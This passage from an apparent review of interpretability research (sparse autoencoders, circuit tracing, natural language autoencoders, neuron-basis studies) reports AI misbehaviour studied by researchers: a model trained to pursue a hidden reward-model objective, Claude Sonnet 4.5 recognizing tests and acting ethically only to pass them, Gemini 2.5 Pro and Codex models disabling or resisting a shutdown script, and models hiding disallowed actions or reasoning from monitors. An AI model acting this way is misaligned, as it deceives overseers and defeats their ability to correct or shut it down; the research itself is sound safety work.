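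*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives reason to doubt another common measure, how accurately an SAE reconstructs its data. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can evidently reconstruct data fairly accurately even when most of its directions are wrong. Conjecture's autoencoder had closely matched the invented features in its own artificial data in 2022, so success on one artificial dataset did not guarantee success on another.

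### Tracing how a model reaches an answer

The case for sparse dictionaries is stronger when the task is to explain the steps between a prompt and an answer, which a linear probe cannot do. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for this and applied it to an 18-layer language model.

The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active dictionary entries. The cross-layer version is designed to handle features spread over several layers, so each entry reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of several later ones. Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a "replacement model" whose entries are easier to interpret than neurons.

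Attention still makes the replacement model complicated. rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the method, explains that the researchers fix the attention patterns and the scaling of activations at the values they take for one particular prompt. All the effects of entries on one another then become linear, so the total input to entry j is a sum:

input to entry j = Σᵢ (strength of entry i × weight from i to j) + other terms

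An earlier entry with a strength of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contributes 0.6. An attribution graph shows the entries as points and these contributions as arrows. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph might show "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together raising the score of "Austin". Researchers can then change the "Texas" entry and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

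In 2021, Elhage and colleagues obtained a similarly readable sum by removing the MLP layers. Circuit tracing includes those layers, but each explanation applies to only one prompt. Anthropic also used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Willison (2025) reports that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring dictionary entries, researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, replicated and extended the work.

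However, the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas, a collection of research notes. It adds that they do not explain why the model attends to one word rather than another, because the method holds attention fixed, and that they are hard to read when an entry's role is to suppress an answer. The replacement model might also reach the right answer by a different route from the original. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only "partially" revealing a model's steps.

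Even so, explaining a quarter of prompts with the MLP layers included is a large improvement on 2021.

### Searching for a hidden objective

SAEs may also help researchers who do not know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim of getting high scores from reward models, the automated systems that score responses during training, even where those scores were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three discovered it, using SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data.

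Finding a model's unknown aim is a more realistic test of an unsupervised method than classifying known concepts, because nobody can train a probe for an aim they have not thought of. But the test does not isolate the contribution of SAEs. The team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, and the lack of either could explain why it did worse.

In 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position* that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and that this distinction reconciles the conflicting results. In the DeepMind project, for example, an SAE entry that responded to question marks led the team to discover that, among their training prompts, only the harmless ones contained questions. The linear probe could have relied on this flaw. The team corrected it before making the comparison,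 which probably helped the probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE entries to find flaws in datasets. One entry led them to ungrammatical sentences that were labelled as grammatical in a well-known dataset. But they found the same problem by examining the mistakes of an ordinary logistic regression classifier. SAEs can clearly help researchers notice things they had not considered, but it is less clear how often a simpler method would have missed them.

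### From superposition to the choice of dictionary

The success of linear probes means superposition is not much of an obstacle to detecting a known concept. Labelled examples are enough to find a useful direction, no matter how many other directions overlap with it. Researchers have bypassed superposition for this purpose, and they did not need SAEs to do so.

SAEs and transcoders have partly solved the problem when the goal is to discover features or explain particular answers. Their units are far more interpretable than neurons, and interventions confirm that some of these units affect the model as their labels suggest. Researchers still cannot list every feature. In 2022, they struggled to find more directions than a layer has dimensions. By 2025, they could find millions but had no reliable way to tell whether they had found the ones the model uses.

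Superposition does not fully explain absorption. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, where there was no superposition. The sparsity penalty that helps an autoencoder separate overlapping features also tends to make it merge features that belong together in a hierarchy. Building larger dictionaries of the same kind would tend to make absorption worse, although Anthropic had described the next obstacle as engineering in its 2023 announcement.

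## Two leading teams set aside complete explanation as their main aim (2025–2026)

Researchers had earlier named properties of neural networks, such as superposition, as obstacles to a complete explanation. In 2025 and 2026, outside critics and then two of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, said that a complete explanation was the wrong near-term aim. Both teams had spent years pursuing one.

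### The argument from complex systems

Outside the two teams, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that neural networks are complex systems, which are hard to explain by studying their parts. Weather forecasters, for example, predict storms from pressure and temperature, which describe vast numbers of molecules at once. Tracking each molecule would produce more information than anyone could use, and nobody could identify a storm from any single molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott wanted researchers to work from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons.

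The size of the largest dictionaries gives this argument some support. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million working entries, all for one point in the model. Reading each for one minute would take a person about 100 years of full-time work, and they would still not know how the entries interact. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would then have to trust their summaries.

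However, the weather example shows only that explaining a complex system by its parts can fail. Biologists explain much of what the body, another complex system, does through its organs and cells. In InceptionV1, researchers explained the curve detectors well enough to rebuild them by hand. We cannot tell from general facts about complex systems whether such successes will extend to a whole language model.

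### Google DeepMind's turn to partial understanding

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, had also lost faith in the original goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him in September 2025, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". That December, Nanda and seven colleagues explained their team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, they would work directly on problems they expected to matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

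One reason was that models had become more interesting to study. They now showed signs of deception, and of recognizing when they were in a test, that researchers could previously only speculate about. The other was disappointment with the progress of reverse-engineering, including the team's own. They listed several obstacles:

- **Superposition.** It remained a problem, especially for features spread over several layers.
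- **Errors in dictionaries.** The gap between a model's activations and the dictionary's copy showed no sign of closing. Larger SAEs kept finding new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the gap was not just interference between features.
- **Self-repair.** When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which can make an important part look unimportant.
- **Long reasoning and use of tools.** A model now often writes thousands of words before it acts. It picks each word partly at random, and that word affects everything afterwards, so explaining how it computes one word covers little of its behaviour.

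In 2022, superposition seemed to be the main threat to the whole program. By this account, self-repair and long reasoning would remain obstacles even if superposition were solved.

The team's view of networks fell between the original hopes and the argument of Hendrycks and Hiscott. Nanda and his colleagues thought that networks have some readable structure, which shows the main factors behind a behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. They thought interpretability had succeeded with the readable structure but made little progress on the rest. They could not rule out that reverse-engineering would work with more time, and wanted it to continue as one bet among several.

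### A test that the model recognized

Their main example came from Anthropic, where a team led by Jack Lindsey helped examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Lindsey's team responded with a steering vector, computed like the difference in means in AxBench but from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In an illustrative pair from *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), one prompt tells the model that it is in a test, and the other tells it that it is talking to a real user. When Lindsey's team subtracted the vector, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better, although the DeepMind team would have predicted in 2024 that SAEs would make this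 kind of steering easier. Nanda concluded that the long search for near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this result.

The 8% figure needs some care because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind raised this possibility but thought it unlikely. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to resort to blackmail, one of the behaviours the tests look for. A model can presumably suspect a test without mentioning it, so researchers cannot easily tell when steering has removed the suspicion itself.

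### Proxy tasks as a check on research

The DeepMind team mainly recommended measuring progress with proxy tasks. A researcher first chooses a goal, called a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently in tests. The proxy task should track progress towards that goal and be measurable on a current model. One example is suppressing this behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. The researcher then starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

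This advice came from the team's experience with SAEs. In the first half of 2024, they worked on making the SAEs' copies of activations more accurate without knowing how much accuracy would be enough or what it would let them do. They learned more once they compared SAEs with simpler methods on particular tasks.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a set of such cases but miss a model that lies more carefully. The team therefore advised researchers to keep looking for ways the task might diverge from the real goal.

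One of the team's own investigations shows that simple methods can help explain a model's behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer and had been warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

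This explanation of one behaviour is useful and required no knowledge of the model's neurons, but it relied on the model writing down its reasons. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change to the prompt. The DeepMind team could not examine those models internally and could only guess why.

The Sonnet 4.5 example is also better evidence for simple methods than for proxy tasks. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful while exploring. The DeepMind team replied that his group had unusually good judgement and early access to new models, so most researchers should not expect the same success from following their curiosity.

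### Objections to the pragmatic approach

In the comments, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who studies the theory of intelligent agents, objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo wanted more work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether it had solved the alignment problem.

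Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. He thought that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could be what prevents a catastrophe, although perhaps no one could confirm this beforehand.

Nanda and his colleagues had partly accepted Ngo's point in the post itself. They agreed that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and said their own team disagreed about how much of it to do. But they believed the field already did too much of it because researchers enjoy it. Neither side had a measurement that could settle this. Historical examples such as Newton's laws are also a biased sample, because people forget the curiosity that led nowhere.

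A later essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, raised a different worry. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach this research has to compete on the same tasks as methods that don't require it. The projects that survive will then be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a risk if researchers only use tasks such as classification. The risk is smaller with tasks that test understanding, such as discovering a model's hidden aim.

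### Anthropic shifts to work that pays off within 18 months

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on December 3, 2026. The team had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It kept some basic research on how models think and how they generalize from training.

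Lindsey was motivated more by current events than by the failures of reverse-engineering. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions their instructions did not allow. Investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, or what in its situation had prompted its behavior.

Investigators could also lose their easiest source of evidence, the model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, the method researchers used to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown will become less useful, and they will have to inspect activations instead.

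Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey wrote that such methods were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This leaves little time to meet the 2027 goal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has set for interpretability.

### Translating activations into text

The most direct of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in ordinary text instead of as a list of dictionary entries.

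Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference:

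z = verbalizer(h)

L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The text is a sequence of separate words, so training cannot pass small corrections back through it as it would through a network's layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "the user is a sailor" stands for something unrelated to sailors. Starting both from an ordinary language model makes this less likely, because both already use words with their usual meanings. The descriptions did read as plausible interpretations, and they became more informative during training on all three Claude models the team tested. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could infer it from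 the conversation.

The team used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. They checked such findings with other interpretability techniques and by changing the prompt. They also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed those with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

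These checks matter because NLAs also invent details. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that NLA descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the model's input text, and that training does not make them less frequent. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

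Chen traced part of the problem to the reward, which is based on how well a description recovers a single set of activations. For example, if an activation were just one number, one description might fit −1 and 1 equally often, while another might fit 0 half the time and −1.41 and 1.41 a quarter of the time each. Both average 0, so the reconstructor's best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1 for each. The two descriptions therefore receive the same reward despite differing in what they imply about the model. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of open models, it kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of invented details.

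In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether NLAs could uncover knowledge that a model had not expressed, recognize when a hint had misled it, and detect when it was making something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some results worse. They reduced false claims and improved the results by changing the method in several ways, such as letting an NLA use activations from several layers and positions in the text.

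*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a description can contain enough clues to identify a set of activations without explaining why the model acted as it did. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true. Researchers can use such a sentence as a lead, but they need to test it another way before relying on it.

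### Activation oracles and the J-lens

Anthropic described activation oracles in December 2025 as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Researchers train them on questions whose answers they already know from the text that produced the activations, so they can correct wrong answers directly. This is an advantage over NLAs, whose training never checks whether their statements are true. But researchers have to think of the right question, and it is uncertain how well an oracle's accuracy on known facts carries over to the cases of most interest, where nobody knows the answer.

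The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a simpler reading, a list of words for the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. If a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good reading from a middle layer would include "Texas", even though the model never writes that word.

A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number at a later stage of a network changes when each number at an earlier stage changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text. This gives one fixed linear map per layer, which converts that layer's activations into words. Because the map is fixed, the lens cannot produce a made-up story as an NLA can, but it can still return irrelevant words.

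Part of the problem is that the average weights every position equally, even though some give very noisy values. For example, if an entry in the table is 1 at 99 positions and −60 at another, the average is only 0.39. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into groups, computes a separate table for each and learns how much weight to give each group. In practice, it mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. The new lens also filters out irrelevant words, and it was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. However, it still produces a list of words, which does not show how the model got from one concept to the next.

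### The case for continuing

Many researchers still pursue the original goal. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 people work on it full-time, including Olah, Bushnaq, Sharkey and Leo Gao. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. The figures are rough, since Sharkey appears under both headings, and they predate Anthropic's announcement of its change of priorities.

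Gao, who had led the work on OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, defended the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the DeepMind post. He argued that understanding a model's mechanisms matters most when two explanations fit its outward behaviour equally well, such as when it might be scheming. The pragmatic approach faces this difficulty if models stop writing down their reasons.

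Only a complete account could also rule out dangerous behaviour altogether, as Elhage and colleagues had hoped to do. In a companion post, Google DeepMind described its aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means looking for evidence about a single suspicious act instead of trying to prove that a model would never do harm. This is far more practical, but finding nothing wrong with one act provides little evidence about the next.

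Others think the obstacles are smaller than they once seemed. Supporters of parameter decomposition hope to split a network's weights into its real mechanisms. Cammarata argued in 2026 that researchers could read neurons directly and had overestimated how tangled networks are. If he is right, the two teams lowered their ambitions partly because of that mistake.

### Bypassing the obstacle or conceding the goal

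Nanda and his colleagues answered the question of whether they were giving up with "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes". They added that their actual goal was AGI safety and that it did not require near-complete reverse-engineering.

Researchers can fairly be said to have bypassed superposition when they investigate a particular incident or adjust a known concept. The steering vector changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour even though superposition was presumably still present. NLAs also work without a dictionary, since they take in all of a layer's activations together and don't need the features separated first. With NLAs, however, the difficulty shifts from finding meaningful units to telling which of the tool's fluent sentences are true. Such tools only partly bypass the obstacle for monitoring as long as Anthropic considers them too unreliable to be its main defence.

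The change is a concession on the goal of ruling out dangerous behaviour altogether. The obstacles to a complete account remain, and removing them is no longer the two teams' main aim. This does not show that the aim is impossible. The DeepMind team judged that it was unlikely to produce useful results soon enough, and Lindsey judged that other work was more urgent. These judgements are harder to test than a claim about superposition, because they affect how many people work on the problem. If most researchers follow the two teams, slow progress on reverse-engineering will be poor evidence that the teams were right.

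## The dispute over whether superposition was the real obstacle to reading neurons (2026)

While the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic were turning away from complete explanation, other researchers returned to studying individual neurons, which the field had largely given up on. Several studies in 2026 found that the MLP neurons of current language models are easier to interpret than most researchers had believed. If these results hold, superposition was not the main reason neurons were hard to read, and much of the work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rested on a misdiagnosis.

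### Circuits built from a few hundred neurons

The first of these studies, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared neurons with SAE entries as parts of circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. It came from Transluce, an AI research organization, and Stanford University, and two of its researchers had also worked on AxBench.

The model had to continue a phrase such as "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In harder versions, other words separated the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each type of phrase, the researchers used 300 pairs of examples to pick the units that mattered most, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. They fixed every unit outside the circuit at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained:

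faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_model − m_none)

Here m is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one, and m_none is its value when every unit is set to its average. Suppose the intact model scores "are" 4 points above the wrong verb, and this gap falls to zero when every unit is set to its average. A circuit that keeps a gap of 3.8 points then has a faithfulness of 0.95. The researchers also did the reverse, setting the circuit's units to their averages and leaving the rest unchanged. If the circuit contains all the relevant units, the gap should disappear.

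About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests, out of roughly 459,000 in the model. SAE entries no longer had an advantage. Two changes to the usual procedure made the difference:

- Earlier comparisons had used the output of each MLP layer, which mixes the neurons together and has no special axes. Using the activations of the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
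- The standard way of estimating how much each unit matters gives noisy results in deep networks. With a newer method, which replaces the network's non-linear steps with linear approximations for each input, the remaining gap between neurons and SAE entries closed.

Arora and colleagues also repeated one of Anthropic's circuit-tracing examples, in which a model names the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting those neurons. Anthropic had needed a transcoder for this. Using neurons also avoids missing information, because they are part of the model rather than an approximate copy of it.

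This is good evidence that neurons can serve as the parts of a circuit, but a neuron with five meanings could still belong to a small circuit for one task. The test also compares two forms of the same verb, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. 200 neurons is also a lot for a person to read when explaining one grammatical choice.

### The cat, the car and the dogs, read again

Nick Cammarata claimed in October 2026 that most neurons have understandable meanings, in an essay of about 26,000 words called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped write *Zoom In* and was now rejecting evidence he had once helped present. He called the essay informal and its argument a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so he has an interest in the field looking promising. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research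 that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Cammarata's first target was the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, that Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects V shapes. A fox's pointed face, a burst of flame and a fireboat's jets of water all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces reduce its activation.

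On this account, the old pictures misled people because researchers made them by adjusting an image to excite a neuron. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that this tended to add whiskers and fur, whether or not exciting the neuron required them. Cammarata's team made the artificial images follow the path of activations that real images produce, and looked at what suppressed the neuron most.

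The other example was the circuit in which a car detector feeds into neurons that seemed to detect dogs. 高 writes that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace this circuit and cut connections in it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. Both a dog and a car seen from the front fit that description.

The superposition explanation also required a later neuron to separate cars from dogs again. Cammarata now writes that no such neuron exists in this circuit. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

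The new reading of the cat-and-car neuron is harder to judge. It accounts for foxes and fireboats, which "cats and cars" does not. But V shapes are common, and people who look for a common thread in a set of images will often find one. In 2020, Olah and colleagues also looked for a subtler concept shared by cats and cars and did not find one. The curve detector study set a better standard because it also checked the weights.

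### What happened when InceptionV1 was retrained

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from an improved version of InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original. He kept the size and training data the same but made ordinary improvements to the architecture, and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

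Superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons. The new version had no more neurons than the old one and learned from the same images, so a shortage should have produced the same mixtures. Cammarata blames faults in the old design that made the later layers "overflow", and says that weak tools made them look even worse. He still gets messy late layers when he retrains the original design, so better tools alone don't explain the difference.

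He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts rather than unrelated ones. For example, the smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had several neurons for particular cars.

In a more extreme test, which 高 describes, Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. This layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten detectors for curves at different angles.

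The squeezed layer is weaker evidence than it seems, because superposition appeared in the toy models of 2022 only when features were sparse. Curves and edges are present in most photographs, so the theory predicts little superposition among them. The experiments across sizes are more relevant because they include late layers, which have rarer features.

"Misdiagnosed" is therefore probably the right verdict for the late layers of InceptionV1. The difficulty was real, but it went away when the design changed, even though the number of neurons stayed the same. This does not rule out features outside individual neurons, and in 2024 Gorton found additional curve detectors in InceptionV1 that cannot be seen in any single neuron.

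### Recursive generalization

Many neurons respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata explains this by recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows during training like a tree, with branches that sprout further branches. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives an example from images, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually respond to broccoli.

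Superposition and recursive generalization can make neurons respond to equally odd lists of inputs. Under superposition, a network combines concepts only because they rarely interfere, so many other combinations would have worked almost as well. Researchers then learn nothing about either concept from a neuron that responds to both cars and cats, and they have to separate the concepts before they can study them. Under recursive generalization, each added concept grew out of an earlier one, so the combination is informative and researchers can study the neuron as it is.

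The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper Cammarata worked on. He says it is now much easier to watch neurons grow over training, and that the pattern holds wherever he has looked. He also followed the least interpretable neurons he could find in the original InceptionV1 design, and reports that they expanded to cover reasonable neighbouring concepts.

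An imaginative observer can connect almost any two things in a few steps, so a chain of associations between a neuron's meanings may be the observer's invention. People in the 2021 BERT study found patterns in most random directions, too. A good test would give judges a mix of real neurons and invented ones, made by combining concepts from different neurons, without telling them which are which. If neurons do follow such chains, the judges should find more convincing ones for the real neurons. Training records allow another test, since a chain also predicts the order in which the meanings should appear.

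### An audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's figures for language models count "poles" rather than neurons. In most current models, a neuron multiplies a gate, which determines how far the neuron is open, by a value that can be positive or negative. The result can therefore be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for others, and these two poles often have different meanings.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, Cammarata estimated the following:

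| Type of pole | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, the project he started at OpenAI explained only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons well, and the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored zero. Those studies examined older models with weaker tools, so the improvement could come from newer models or better tools.

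### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, followed on November 10. Cammarata was one of the five researchers, all at Goodfire, so the paper is not an independent check of his essay. But it reports three tests that neurons could have failed, where the essay gave an overall impression.

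The first measured how many neurons matter at once. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert blocks to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the most positive 3% and the most negative 3% of its activations.

They then asked how many roles each neuron plays. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than comparing the texts that activate it. They grouped the occasions on which these connections were similar and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. An exception was a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

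The last test concerned descriptions. AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a short account of it, which another model then used in three ways:

- It decided whether the neuron would activate in a given passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- It predicted the neuron's activation word by word. The researchers removed the neuron and put these predictions in its place, which undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This covered only strong activations.
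- It wrote passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results are much better than OpenAI's in 2023. The word-by-word test is the most convincing, because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses from the neuron. The 95% figure is less impressive because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description would do well. Passages about neighbouring states would be a harder test. Writing a passage that strongly activates a neuron shows that the description is partly right, but not that it is complete.

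Tigges and colleagues acknowledged that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but argued that the important activations of a typical neuron have a few functions that a short description can cover.

### Judging neurons by what they add

Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap reached a similar conclusion through Anthropic's program for research fellows, in two posts published on November 23. They started from each neuron's output, which is a fixed list of numbers multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the residual stream. They translated these lists into words with the J-lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers.

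One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John", although by the usual method it looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

They used this approach to answer three objections to working with neurons:

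| Objection | What Shone and Dunlap found |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to several unrelated things | It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled |
| Representations change from layer to layer | A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers |
| Facts are spread over many neurons | Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts |

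The 1% figure matters because superposition predicts something different. If unrelated features shared a neuron, its output should often contain several of them, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted ones. However, the figure counts only content that the J-lens can translate into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the concepts a model is ready to verbalize as a small set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron could write "John" and also contribute to that processing in a way the lens cannot show.

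In the second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They selected neurons using the neurons' descriptions and outputs, without training on labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. In AxBench, SAE entries had done much worse at steering than simple alternatives, although the two studies are not directly comparable.

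Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by training them to misbehave in response to a trigger. The most practical finding was that most of the "unlearning" methods Shone and Dunlap tested, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, seemed to hide knowledge about cyberattacks rather than delete it. They found this by comparing each neuron before and after the unlearning training.

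### Why many researchers were unconvinced

Cammarata's essay drew strong praise, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Several prominent specialists disagreed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of where the field stands. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

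Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Knowing the main job of every neuron is like having a correct list of a program's variables without knowing what the program does with them. Nanda's reaction also fits the list of obstacles his team had published the year before. Some of those obstacles, such as self-repair and long chains of reasoning, would be just as troublesome if every neuron had one meaning.

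The criticism that the essay was only a hunch was fairer in October than in late November, after the two follow-ups had appeared. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Another group of critics, inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result applies to other models (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). For each of 23 open models, they measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The models had 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token.

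| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

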